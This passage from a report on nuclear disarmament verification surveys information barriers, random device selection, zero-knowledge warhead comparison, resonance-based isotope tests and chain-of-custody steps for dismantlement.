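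The partners also had to decide how much the inspectors should try to prove. Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* describes four options. The IAEA could accept only material with no secrets left in it. It could accept secret forms without trying to establish that they were warheads or warhead parts. It could confirm that they were, down to the model. Or it could begin earlier, when the warhead came off its missile. The partners chose the second option, so the attribute method was developed in a project that deliberately did not ask whether the material came from warheads, which is the most important question in verifying dismantlement. That was reasonable for an agreement about surplus plutonium, since a kilogram under permanent monitoring is out of use wherever it came from, but it is not enough for an inspector following a warhead.

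Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, lists the three questions that the instrument had to answer:

- Is there plutonium in the container?
- Is it weapons-grade?
- Is its mass above a threshold set for that facility?

The instrument estimates the mass of plutonium from neutrons and gamma rays. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously far more often than plutonium-239 and releases neutrons in small bursts, so a detector can estimate the amount of plutonium-240 by counting how many neutrons arrive close together. Dividing that amount by plutonium-240's share of the plutonium, which is determined from the gamma rays, gives the total. If there are 120 grams of plutonium-240 and it makes up 6 percent of the plutonium, the container holds about 2 kilograms of plutonium.

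The legal work went almost as far as the technical work. Existing voluntary agreements were unsuitable, partly because they required the owner to declare properties of the material that it could not legally reveal. The partners drafted a model agreement under which a state could choose what material to submit but could not later withdraw it for use in weapons. To decide how many containers to check, they assumed that the loss of about 1 percent of the monitored stock could be strategically important, though they never formally adopted the figure. They also largely settled how inspections would begin at two storage sites, Mayak in Russia and Savannah River in the United States.

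In Shea's account, politics ended the project. A separate American and Russian agreement in 2000 on disposing of plutonium had already drawn attention away from it. The two countries were close to accepting the model agreement in November 2001. But the Bush administration did not support the disarmament agenda that NPT members had adopted in 2000, which included the Initiative, and Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. Shea later wrote that the new administrations "decided to end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Mayhew adds that this was easier because the Initiative was only a feasibility study and did not commit anyone to submit material.

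In its final report in 2002, the working group said no technical problem prevented the IAEA from taking on the job. This was generous, because the group had worked out its method only for plutonium, not for the highly enriched uranium in many weapons, and no finished instrument had passed both sides' checks. A year earlier, Shea had called authentication the IAEA's most difficult task. The partners had also not agreed on costs, which one unofficial estimate put at 10 million dollars a year, or on how hard plutonium had to be to recover before monitoring could stop. Mayhew thinks they could probably have resolved all of this with more time. That seems likely for the costs but less likely for authentication, which is still a problem today.

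### The prototype at Sarov

American and Russian laboratories kept working together after the Initiative ended. At Sarov, one of Russia's weapons laboratories, scientists built a prototype called the AVNG, a large box with neutron and gamma-ray detectors inside. It tested whether plutonium was present, whether its mass was above 2 kilograms, and whether its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. *AVNG system demonstration* reports that they demonstrated it to an American and Russian audience in June 2009, using several plutonium sources of more than a kilogram each. Mayhew reports that Russian security officials were satisfied. The IAEA would still have to authenticate the equipment before using it.

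All information barriers share a weakness. MacArthur, Langner and colleagues observe that lights too simple to reveal a secret also give an inspector little reason to believe them. The designers therefore gave the box two modes. In the open mode, it measured plutonium with no secret properties, and visitors could see the spectra and count rates as well as the lights. In the secure mode, used for secret items, they saw only the lights. If the lights agreed with the full data in the open mode, visitors had some reason to believe them in the secure mode.

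This only works if the box measures the same way in both modes. A dishonest builder might design one that gave correct results while visitors could see the data and a false green when they could not. The detectors therefore received no signal showing which mode was on. The box could go into open mode only with a special container inside, typically marked by a notch or groove. *AVNG authentication features* also lists measuring in random order, which would make it harder to prepare a false result for a particular item.

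American scientists had built a similar system and shown it to Russian visitors. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* describes how the visitors picked a sample of plutonium oxide for a second measurement, to check that the results were consistent. The Americans then tried to breach the barrier, and the system shut itself down. Afterwards the visitors could examine the equipment closely and question the experts. But the Americans had designed, built and certified the system themselves, and the visitors had only a limited opportunity to check whether it contained anything else.

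### The device that Britain and Norway built

The British and Norwegians started on their own barrier in 2007 and designed it together from the beginning. If one country builds the device alone, the other has to search for hidden features in something it did not design. The partners hoped that agreeing on the specification would help each of them understand every part of the device well enough to trust it. Joint design also protected secrets. Because Norwegians took part throughout, the team could never discuss or use information that might help someone make a weapon. This made the design easier to publish, but it also kept the team from adjusting the device to fit a real warhead.

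The first version detected cobalt-60, which let the team discuss every technical problem freely, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*. Each country built one prototype to the agreed design, with a gamma-ray detector connected to a box of electronics. Høibråten describes the system as modular, portable, battery-powered and easy to operate, with cheap parts that anyone could buy. The team tested the prototypes in May and June 2009, and the inspectors used both in the June exercise.

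Cobalt-60 was an easy target because it emits two strong gamma rays at widely separated energies and the prototypes only had to detect its presence. After 2010 the team developed the device further to measure plutonium and check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above a threshold. In autumn 2012 they tried it at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on samples of several hundred grams with a range of isotopic ratios. Inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, were present. The team then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 tested it on internationally recognised reference samples of plutonium.

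These were laboratory tests on known material. Norway and the United Kingdom used them to estimate how often the device would wrongly pass or fail a sample, but their 2015 paper gives no figures. They also stressed that the device was a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection. The samples were much smaller than the several-kilogram sources at Sarov, and the device did not measure mass. The results are a reasonable sign that a simple, jointly designed instrument can measure the ratio, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform on an unknown object in a working weapons plant.

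The team kept the device simple mainly to help the people who had to check it. If one side does not understand a component, the other side could hide a transmitter or a switch in it. With ordinary commercial parts in separate modules, each side can buy its own copies, take them apart and compare them. Software is harder to inspect, so the team wrote it twice to find out which version was easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, a fairly readable programming language, but an inspector also has to trust the compiler that translates it into machine instructions. The other was in assembly code, which is much closer to those instructions but more tedious to read.

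Keeping less secret information in the instrument also makes the job easier. *Prototype for Unclassified Algorithm* describes a later device, also made from common commercial parts, that never stores a spectrum. It weights each pulse by its energy and adds the result to, or subtracts it from, a few running totals. At the end it compares the totals with the values expected for weapons-grade plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Anyone who broke into the device afterwards would find much less than in one that had saved the whole spectrum.

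Publishing the British and Norwegian method allowed other people to find faults in it. In *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, a group of Norwegian scientists re-examined the data from the original plutonium samples (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019). They reported preliminary findings of discrepancies in how the software fitted the peaks. They also thought the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, and they examined how other radioactive sources could distort the result. Background radiation matters a lot here because the host controls the building. Stray gamma rays near the two peaks could change the calculated ratio, and the inspector could not tell this from the light alone.

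### Who has the device last?

The host certifies the device and the inspector authenticates it, and each has good reason to want to check it last. If the inspector checks it first, the host could then add a switch that always turns on the green light. If the host checks it first, the inspector could then add a hidden recorder and carry away the spectrum of a warhead. Whoever checks first has to rely on the other side's good faith, which verification is supposed to work without.

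The Trilateral Initiative faced this problem. Shea reported in 2001 that any such instrument would have to be made in the country that used it, which would also certify it. This ruled out the IAEA's normal ways of authenticating equipment. Supplying its own equipment would not have helped the IAEA much. According to Mayhew, the United States or Russia would have examined it by undisclosed methods, and might have rejected it without explanation or never returned it. The partners eventually agreed to design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together, but the Initiative ended before they could do so.

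MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, point out that hosts demand total confidence that no secret will leak, whereas inspectors usually have to accept "appropriate" confidence in the result. They argue that this is offset because most agreements are reciprocal, so a host that abuses its position will soon face the same treatment when it inspects, and because either side can refuse to accept the design. Reciprocity applies to the United States and Russia, but not to Norway. A non-nuclear-weapon state has no warheads for the other side to inspect, so it can only refuse the design, and its refusal may do the host little harm.

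The host and the inspector want mostly the same things from a design. MacArthur and colleagues list fourteen principles, including simplicity, complete documentation and parts that anyone can inspect, and ten of them are useful to both sides. The host also insists that the device must not reveal secrets when it breaks or retain any when the power is off. The inspector cares more about seals and protection against tampering, because the device is kept in the host's building.

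Joint design is a partial answer because inspectors know what the device should contain, but they still don't know whether the copy in the host's plant matches the design. Joint design is also slow. MacArthur, Langner and colleagues found it extremely difficult with two parties and expected each additional party to make it harder. Even the AVNG was only partly a joint design.

### Choosing devices at random

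MacArthur, Hauck and Thron propose that the two sides design the device together and that the host certify several identical copies. The inspector then picks one at random for the inspection and one or more others to take home, where the inspector can take them apart and compare them with the design. The rest are stored under both sides' seals as spares. The copy for the inspection stays with the host, so the host knows that the inspector has not altered it. Both sides test this copy together before using it. The inspector also knows that the host could not have predicted which copies would leave the country.

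Suppose there are 10 devices, the host has altered 5, and the inspector takes home 3 at random. The inspector can choose 3 devices from 10 in C(10,3) = 120 ways, and C(5,3) = 10 of those choices include only unaltered devices. The chance of finding at least one altered device is therefore 1 − 10/120, or about 92 percent.

However, altering half of the devices would be a poor way to cheat. The host succeeds if the device for the inspection is altered and the 3 that leave are not. The best number to alter is 2:

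| Devices altered, out of 10 | Inspector finds at least one among 3 | Altered device used and none found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 53% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 71% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 83% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 92% | 6.0% |

A host that alters two devices has about one chance in eight of cheating successfully and a less than even chance of escaping detection. Most governments would probably find those odds unattractive, especially if they had to take the risk repeatedly. Over five inspections, each with two altered devices in a new set of ten, the host has about a 2 percent chance of never being caught.

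These figures assume that the choice is random and that nobody swaps or alters a device after it. The copies taken home must never have measured a secret item, or the host would not let them leave. Most importantly, the figures assume that the inspector always recognises an altered device when examining one.

That last assumption is the least realistic. If the inspector recognises an altered device only half the time, the chance falls from 92 percent to 59 percent. At the 4 percent detection rate of the laboratory inspectors in Field Test 34, it would be below 6 percent. Those inspectors were watching laboratory work in the 1960s and had no agreed design to compare with an identical device, so a modern team should do better. Taking more devices home still helps little if the team cannot find a well-hidden change.

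Random choice also does not protect against a fault that every copy shares. If a commercial chip has a weakness that only the host knows about, all ten devices will match each other and the agreed design. The inspectors could find the weakness only by understanding the chip itself, which is another reason to use simple parts.

The joint test just before the inspection could help. Normally a tester would measure a source whose properties the instrument's builder did not know, but a realistic source for this instrument contains several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium and has to be in the host's building. MacArthur and colleagues could not see how to put such a source into the device without the host knowing which one it was. They suggested using a generator that imitates the detector's signals, which would test everything except the detector, but nobody had studied the idea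 in detail.

They also warned that random selection could become expensive and awkward, and that people often recommended it without understanding how it would work in practice. The British and Norwegian trial with seals in 2010 supports the warning, since both teams lost sight of the seals at times between choosing and applying them. A set of ten detectors would need to be watched just as closely for much longer.

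## Can warheads be compared without measuring any secret?

An information barrier records a secret and then hides it, so both sides have to trust its electronics. Since about 2012, researchers, most of them at American universities and laboratories, have looked for ways to keep the secret out of the equipment. Their methods compare one warhead with another instead of checking it against a list of attributes.

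### Finding a genuine warhead to compare with

Under the template method, inspectors accept one item as a genuine warhead of a particular type and compare every later item of that type with it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the attribute method is weak because once both sides have agreed on thresholds, the host knows exactly which fakes will pass. It is much harder to make a fake that matches a real warhead in its materials, amounts and shape.

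But a match only shows that two items are alike. In September 2014, specialists in cryptography, arms control and radiation detection reviewed the idea at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) records their main objection, that all the host's items could match each other and still be no different from an empty container. More precise comparison does not help with this initialisation problem, which Britain and Norway had also left unsolved.

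The usual proposal is to take the reference item from a deployed weapon. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2017) describes a version in which inspectors arrive at a missile base unannounced, pick a missile at random and take a warhead from it into joint custody. A state depends on its deployed missiles to deter attack, so it is unlikely to put fakes on them. Inspectors could also take warheads from several missiles and compare them. A mixture of real and fake warheads would fail the comparison, and if a tenth of the missiles carried fakes, the chance that three warheads picked at random were all fake would be about 0.1 percent.

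The argument is convincing for missiles on alert. It is weaker for bombs and short-range weapons that stay in storage, because a few fakes among them would do less harm to the deterrent. It does not work for a retired type that is no longer deployed anywhere. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) treats the question as open, because a complete answer requires classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile.

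### The Glaser–Barak–Goldston protocol

In the 1980s cryptographers invented zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains how the idea applies here. Alice has two cups, each with N marbles, and wants to convince Bob that the numbers are equal without telling him N. She prepares two buckets with 100 − N marbles in each and empties one cup into each bucket. Bob counts 100 marbles in each bucket, which reveals nothing about N. To stop Alice from preparing a different bucket for each cup, Bob can choose which cup goes into which bucket.

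The warhead version uses neutrons instead of marbles. The host sends a beam of neutrons through the item towards a bank of detectors. Dense parts stop more of the neutrons, so the detectors record a radiograph that would reveal the warhead's design. To prevent this, the host first loads each detector with the complement of the radiograph, which is the count that detector needs to reach the same total as all the others. *A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014) describes the purpose as never measuring the sensitive information, so that nobody has to hide it.

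Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out a full procedure:

1. The two sides agree on the total that each detector should show and on a statistical test for deciding whether a result is flat.
2. The host makes a batch of detectors. The inspector chooses which ones to use and can take the others home to check how they respond to neutrons.
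3. With the inspector absent, the host preloads one set of detectors for the reference item and one for each item under inspection. It does this for every angle and neutron energy that the inspector might request.
4. The inspector names an angle and an energy. The host brings the corresponding sets, and the inspector decides at random which set goes with which item.
5. The host exposes the items to the beam. Each side uses its own instrument to check that the source delivers the agreed dose.
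6. Both sides read the detectors. If every detector shows the agreed total, apart from random variation, the items match.
7. The inspector picks some detectors to reset and expose again, to confirm that they work.

In simulations that Glaser (2015) presented at Los Alamos, the agreed total was 5,000. Suppose one detector behind a genuine warhead would register 3,200 counts. The host preloads an average of 1,800, so the mean total is 5,000. Neutron counts vary at random, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the mean, about 71 here. If the host has removed some material and 10 percent more neutrons get through, the detector will show about 320 counts too many, or 4.5 standard deviations. In a single detector, chance alone would produce such a large deviation less than once in 100,000 measurements.

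The preload also has to vary at random. If the host always loaded exactly 1,800 counts, only the 3,200 from the warhead would vary, and the standard deviation would be about 57 instead of 71. After a hundred or so measurements, an inspector could detect the smaller spread, square it and recover the 3,200. The inspector could then reconstruct the radiograph by repeating this for every detector. If the host makes the preload with a real neutron source, the preload's variance is 1,800 and the total variance is 5,000, the same as the inspector would see with nothing in the beam.

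### The odds for a cheat

Suppose the host presents one fake next to the genuine reference. If both preloads are made for the genuine warhead, the fake will not give a flat result. The host does better to prepare one preload for each item and hope that the inspector matches each preload to the item it was made for, which happens half the time. If the inspector chooses again with fresh preloads in each round, the host's chance of avoiding detection for ten rounds is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

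Real tests also miss some mismatches. Philippe and colleagues calculate that with ten items, including the reference, and a test that passes a mismatched item one time in ten, the host could have up to a 19 percent chance of escaping detection in one round. Replacing all nine other items with fakes is no riskier for the host than replacing one, because in both cases the host needs the inspector to pair one odd preload with one odd item. However, if the inspector pairs them differently, the result is also no longer flat, and the uneven counts may reveal something about the real warhead.

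The procedure suits an inspector from a non-nuclear-weapon state. Choosing detectors, counting and running a statistical test require no knowledge of weapon design.

### The 2016 experiment

Philippe and colleagues tested the central idea at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and stainless steel in patterns under an aluminium hood to stand in for warheads. A small generator produced about 100 million neutrons a second at 14 million electronvolts, an energy at which neutrons penetrate heavy materials well. A slot in the shielding directed a fan-shaped beam at the cubes and at a row of seven detectors behind them.

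Each detector was a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets of a liquid kept above its boiling point. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. The tube therefore stores the count without electronics, and about ten minutes under high pressure resets it. Gamma rays do not affect it. The team counted the bubbles in photographs and corrected for those hidden behind others.

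They measured each arrangement ten times and added up the counts, aiming for a total of about 1,190 bubbles in each detector.

| Arrangement of the cubes | Probability that chance alone would give a result this uneven |
|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube added | Less than one in a trillion |
| One steel cube removed | Less than one in a trillion |
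| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% |

The matching item passed. Three of the four fakes failed decisively, but the fourth would have passed a test that rejected only results with a probability below 1 percent. The team recommended a stricter criterion or more measurements to detect changes as small as the one in that fake.

The experiment was also not perfectly zero-knowledge. The team calculated the preloads from ten radiographs of the reference, and random errors in those radiographs made the expected spread of the totals depend partly on how many neutrons the object let through. A host can reduce this leak by measuring the reference for longer. The test used only one angle, one neutron energy and seven detectors, whereas Glaser and colleagues assumed 5,400 detector positions in their 2012 simulation.

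### Leaks from honest mistakes

The Sandia reviewers liked the inspector's last-minute choice, which they thought could be useful with other instruments too. They were more worried that an honest measurement could go wrong and reveal secret information. If the beam failed to switch on, the detectors would show only the preload, which is the secret picture in reverse. If the warhead were slightly out of position, its internal edges would appear as lines of high and low counts. Errors too small to notice in one inspection could add up over many. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues suggest in *Zero Knowledge Protocol* that all the detectors be tipped into a box before anyone reads them, so that inspectors could see that a count was wrong but not where it came from, though they were not sure that even this would hide everything.

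Inspectors would also want to see the system reject a fake before they trusted it, but a rejection can leak secret information. Repetition is also slow. The reviewers expected each measurement to take tens of minutes to hours, and doubted that anyone could do many more than tens of them per object. Ten rounds with two items would require twenty exposures, which would take twenty hours at an hour each if done one at a time.

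They also noticed that the purposes differ. In a cryptographic zero-knowledge proof, Bob is convinced but cannot convince anyone else, because he could have made up the record himself. In disarmament, other governments want to know that the host and the inspector are not colluding. The protocol does not give them that assurance, so states that want it would have to send their own inspectors or rely on an organisation they trust.

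### Telling isotopes apart

Fast neutrons interact similarly with most heavy isotopes. Hecla and Danagoulian warn that a host could therefore replace weapons-grade plutonium with reactor-grade plutonium or depleted uranium, which are easier to spare. Researchers at Princeton have proposed measuring at several neutron energies to detect such a swap. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) instead used resonances, the energies at which the nuclei of a given isotope absorb radiation especially strongly.

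In the method that Vavrek and colleagues tested, X-rays with a wide range of energies pass through the object, and each isotope absorbs some of those at its own resonance energies. The remaining X-rays hit a foil containing the same isotopes, and the foil re-emits radiation at those energies. The more uranium in the object, the weaker the uranium signal from the foil. Shielded detectors record only the radiation from the foil. The host keeps the foil's thickness secret, so the inspector can't calculate how much uranium is in the object. But if the same foil gives different signals for the reference and the candidate, the two objects differ.

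The team used plates of depleted uranium between blocks of plastic that represented explosive, and made fakes by replacing the uranium with lead. They set the alarm to trigger at a difference of three standard deviations from the reference. Three fakes with all the uranium replaced differed by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, and one with half replaced differed by 4.6. A genuine object measured again the next day differed by 1.7 and passed. The measurements took about an hour per object, but these objects were much thinner than a warhead. The team calculated that, for realistic designs, a purpose-built facility with a beam 200 times stronger and ten times as many detectors would need 15 to 20 minutes per angle for one uranium model and about five hours for the hardest plutonium model. They estimated that the facility would cost around 5 million dollars.

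Nuclei also have resonances with slow neutrons. Hecla and Danagoulian simulated a plutonium pit behind a mask whose shape was the complement of the pit's, so that every neutron crossed the same total thickness. The simulated image looked like that of a flat plate, and 100,000 neutrons were enough to distinguish weapons-grade from reactor-grade plutonium. The inspector could learn an upper limit on the amount of plutonium in the pit, but the host could make the mask thick enough to make that limit useless.

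Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, moved from simulation to experiment and replaced the shaped mask with a simpler filter. They had no plutonium, so they used molybdenum and tungsten in place of two of its isotopes. With measurements of about five minutes, they identified both objects that had the wrong mixture. A box with the right mixture but the wrong shape passed when the beam hit it head-on, but failed when they turned it 45 and 90 degrees. Identical objects passed at all three angles. A hollow sphere with the wrong radius could still pass if inspectors only rotated it about its centre, so they would also have to move it sideways.

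Engel and Danagoulian estimate that 6.5 centimetres of high explosive would reduce a beam of slow neutrons about a thousandfold, so they propose measuring the bare pit. The host would first have to take apart both the reference and candidate warheads, out of the inspectors' sight but in an area where nobody could carry anything in or out. The method therefore depends on a secure chain of custody during dismantlement.

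In both MIT experiments the inspector saw detailed spectra, which the host had disguised with a secret foil or filter. Neither team claimed that its method was zero-knowledge. In the newest work, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026), Kowitt, Moore and colleagues limited what the inspector sees by building a circuit that counts neutrons only within agreed energy ranges, blocks the rest, and shows the count on a row of lights. The circuit has no digital chips. Its parts, about 500 in total, are large enough to X-ray or test one by one, and the raw signal passes through only 15 of them. With a small neutron generator and a secret uranium foil, the team distinguished highly enriched uranium, representing a genuine item, from depleted uranium, representing a fake.

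This brings back the information barrier, but in a form that is much easier to check. The team had not worked out how to authenticate the detector, cables and power supply, or how to guard against someone swapping a part during manufacture or shipping. They also cite a recent Chinese proposal for a zero-knowledge protocol that uses deep learning, so interest in these methods is no longer limited to the United States.

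| Work | Type of evidence | Test objects | What the inspector sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaser and colleagues | Simulation | Simplified plutonium pit | Two random patterns and the difference between them |
| Philippe and colleagues | Experiment | Aluminium and steel cubes | Flat counts if the items match |
| Vavrek and colleagues | Experiment | Depleted uranium, with lead as the fake | X-ray spectrum from a secret foil |
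| Hecla and Danagoulian | Simulation | Weapons-grade and reactor-grade plutonium pits | Image and spectrum through a secret mask |
| Engel and Danagoulian | Experiment | Molybdenum and tungsten | Neutron spectrum through a secret filter |
| Kowitt and colleagues | Experiment | Highly enriched uranium, with depleted uranium as the fake | Counts in two energy ranges |

### Measuring what leaks

If a method is not perfectly zero-knowledge, the host needs to know how much information the method reveals. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (Macdonald and Kemp, 2018) measures how far a result moves the inspector's beliefs towards the truth. Suppose the inspector gives the true value of some property a probability of 10 percent before the measurement and 40 percent afterwards. The probability has doubled twice, so the inspector has learned log₂(40/10) = 2 bits. A result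 that misleads the inspector counts as negative learning. The more common entropy-based measure captures only how certain the inspector has become, so it would count a confident wrong answer as a leak.

Averaged over many warheads and measurements, the learning has two parts:

learning = I(Θ; X) + D(p_true(X) ‖ p₀(X))

Here Θ is the secret property and X is the data. The first term, which Macdonald and Kemp call natural learning, is the information that the data carry about the property. The host can calculate it without knowing anything about the inspector. The second term, corrective learning, measures how far the data differ from what the inspector expected. It is never negative, so the sum of the two terms is at least the natural learning, but it has no general maximum.

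This matters for inspections by non-nuclear-weapon states because an inspector who starts with worse information about warheads may learn more from the same measurement than a weapons designer would. But Macdonald and Kemp tested their measure on simulated warheads with a single numerical property, and did not use it to score any of the proposed protocols.

Repeated measurements can also leak information. Some of the MIT designs use a single detector that adds up all the radiation reaching it. If 90 percent of one ray and 10 percent of another get through, the average is 50 percent, the same as if 50 percent of each had, so one reading reveals little about the object's shape. But inspectors turn the object to catch fakes, and each angle gives them another equation they can use to work out the shape. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament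 Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) presents a method for reconstructing an object from a limited number of such readings, even when they are noisy, and implements it for objects with rotational symmetry.

Their calculation shows that a single detector is not enough protection over many angles, but it leaves out the secret foil, so it does not show that anyone could defeat the whole MIT scheme. To protect measurements over many angles, Engel and Danagoulian changed the filter at each one, so that every new equation adds a new unknown. Vavrek and colleagues found a similar problem with spectra, where several peaks from one isotope might provide enough equations to work out its thickness. Their solution is to add plates of unknown thickness to the object, so that the inspector can calculate only an upper limit.

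### Sealed records of declared warheads

Comparing warheads does not tell an inspector how many the host has or where they are. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, apply zero-knowledge proofs to that information. Their system gives every warhead a "passport", a chain of records covering each movement, repair or change of status until dismantlement. Whenever something happens to a warhead, its owner does two things:

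- It sends the other side a commitment, a short code calculated from the new record. The code hides the contents, but the owner cannot change them later without being caught.
- It attaches a mathematical proof that the new record follows the treaty's rules, for example that the warhead went to a permitted site and that the journey took a plausible time.

At agreed intervals, each side can challenge the other to open parts of old records, such as a location or the link to the previous entry. Until then, the recipient cannot tell which records belong to the same warhead, or even how many warheads there are. In one example, a blizzard delays a Russian train by 24 hours, so Russia cannot prove that the journey met the time limit. Russia has to mark the record as an exception and explain why, and the United States can accept the explanation or refer it to a joint commission.

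The two countries do not trust each other's cryptographic standards, so the code combines an American algorithm with a Russian one and remains binding if either is sound. In a prototype with invented data, each proof took about 33 minutes to produce and less than 25 milliseconds to check. Ten thousand records a day for thirty years would take up about 22 gigabytes. The project showed an early version to the US State Department in 2023, and its funders include the governments of Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden.

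The cryptography proves that the records are consistent, but not that they are true. Perry and Zhukov expect states to enter accurate data for two reasons. The records would come from the databases that states use to manage their own weapons, where errors are dangerous, and foreign intelligence might expose a false set. This is a good argument against falsifying thousands of entries, but it is less convincing against leaving a few warheads out of the records. Perry and Zhukov accept that the system would have to work alongside on-site inspections. The system also handles only two countries so far, and they leave a version for more members to future work.

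### What still stands in the way

None of these experiments used a nuclear weapon or a weapon component. Real pits differ slightly from one another, so a sensitive test might reject genuine ones. Plutonium changes as it ages, though Engel and Danagoulian calculate that pits made less than ten years apart should still match. They could not determine how much difference manufacturing causes, because the tolerances are classified. Weapons laboratories would have to test this, and partners from non-nuclear-weapon states probably could not see the results.

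The equipment is also far more complicated than a seal or a Geiger counter. Some of these methods need a particle accelerator, and all of them need precise alignment and a stable beam. Negotiators would have to agree on the length of each measurement, the strength of the beam, the energy ranges, the number of angles and how large a deviation counts as cheating. Few diplomats are likely to know the mathematics behind these choices, yet diplomats would have to defend a verdict based on probability to governments used to counting missiles.

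The Glaser–Barak–Goldston protocol also requires the reference warhead to be present at every comparison, and the inspectors have to be sure each time that it is the same one they took from the missile. The seals and surveillance protecting it would have to last as long as the inspections do.

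## How is one warhead followed from deployment to the storage of its parts?

Inspectors learn little from comparing a warhead with a reference item unless both are the items they selected earlier. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which has about thirty member states, has drawn up a detailed plan for tracking them. By the end of 2017, it had divided a retiring warhead's route into 14 steps. Switzerland and the United States (2024) describe these steps in *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* as a conceptual road map, which the members then explored through exercises and demonstrations.

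### The fourteen steps

The Partnership assumes that the host makes a declaration at every step, and that inspectors see closed containers at the plant.

| Step | What happens | What inspectors would check | Where a diversion could occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The warhead comes off its missile or aircraft and goes into storage at the base | The declaration, and the first tag and seal | The host presents a fake before anyone has tagged it |
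| 3–5 | It travels to long-term storage, waits there, then travels to the dismantlement plant | Tags and seals, against the host's notices of movement | Someone swaps the container or its contents on the way |
| 6–7 | It waits in a store at the plant, then moves to the dismantlement area | Tags, seals, radiation, signs of explosive, and the building against its plans | The container leaves by a route the inspectors don't know about |
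| 8 | Workers take it apart | The room before and after, and everything that crosses its boundary | Material stays hidden in the room or leaves in another container |
| 9–10 | The parts move to a temporary store at the plant | The contents of each container, and new seals | A part disappears between the room and the store |
| 11–12 | The parts go to monitored storage elsewhere | Seals and inventories | Someone swaps a part in transit or removes it later |
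| 13–14 | The parts go to a disposition plant, which puts them beyond use | The material going in, against the record | The host holds some of it back |

The Partnership calls steps 6 to 10 the basic dismantlement scenario and has studied them most closely. If the record starts there, however, inspectors first see the container at the plant and cannot confirm that the warhead came off a deployed missile. *Walkthrough Exercise Summary* (Dunn, 2017) reports that one participant in a Partnership exercise raised the possibility of applying tags and seals at the base instead.

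### The walkthrough exercise

In that one-day exercise on 27 June 2017, members of the Partnership's three working groups talked through steps 6 to 10 for the first of many warheads, with an international inspection team. They had advisers from nuclear-weapon states but no surrogate. They assumed that the host would cooperate fully and that the inspectors had already authenticated their equipment.

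Participants agreed that established tags and seals could preserve the chain of custody inside a plant. But a seal shows only that nobody has opened a container since the seal went on, so inspectors also have to measure what is inside. The working definition of fissile material was more than 500 grams of plutonium with at least 90 percent plutonium-239, or of uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235. They thought plutonium would be easier to confirm than uranium. Confirming uranium may require sending a beam of neutrons into the container, which raises safety problems when it holds a live warhead. One technical adviser doubted that this would ever be possible.

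Explosive was even harder to verify, because the instruments might show only that it could be present, and the group never settled on a minimum quantity. Some participants suggested that inspectors concentrate on the fissile material, but most wanted to keep the explosive in the definition of dismantlement, since even weak evidence that the two had been separated adds some confidence. Another suggestion was for inspectors to watch the host burn the explosive afterwards.

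Weighing containers would let inspectors check that those of one type were consistent, but participants from weapon states worried that the lifting equipment could reveal classified information about the warhead.

The exercise also assumed 14 working days per warhead, or roughly 20 warheads a year. At that rate a state would need 25 years to dismantle 500 warheads one at a time. One weapon-state participant thought a plant used only for dismantlement would cost too much, but Dunn notes that large reductions could provide enough dismantlement work to keep such a plant fully occupied.

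The participants concluded that multilateral monitoring should be possible. This is a reasonable judgement about the plan's logic, but a discussion cannot show whether people would carry out the plan correctly. Nobody was willing to estimate how much confidence inspectors could reach or how much governments would need.

### Seals, cameras and portals

Some seals record when they are opened. One is the Electronic Optical Sealing System, which the IAEA uses at civilian nuclear plants. A laser continually checks a loop of optical fibre, and the system records the date, time and duration of any opening. Safety rules may keep electronic seals away from a complete warhead, because the seals could transmit energy into it. Any seal must also let staff reach the warhead quickly in an emergency.

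Inspectors rely on cameras when they cannot keep watch themselves. Universität Hamburg's *Documentation of the NuDiVe 2022 exercise* describes an exercise at Jülich in Germany, where the organisers installed five cameras that also filmed one another. The host could review the footage before releasing it, so the inspectors needed a way to detect any editing. A host employee ran the files through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The inspectors' office received the code by voice and could recalculate it when the files arrived.

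A portal monitor is a gateway with radiation detectors on both sides. The one at Jülich used neutron and gamma-ray detectors and could detect 50 grams of plutonium that had no significant shielding. Participants in the walkthrough would have put portal monitors at the entrance to the dismantlement area but not inside, where the sensitive work takes place. They also suggested weighing other containers and checking their papers to catch any material leaving in them. Weighing could help reveal heavy shielding inside a container.

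### Inferring what happened in a closed room

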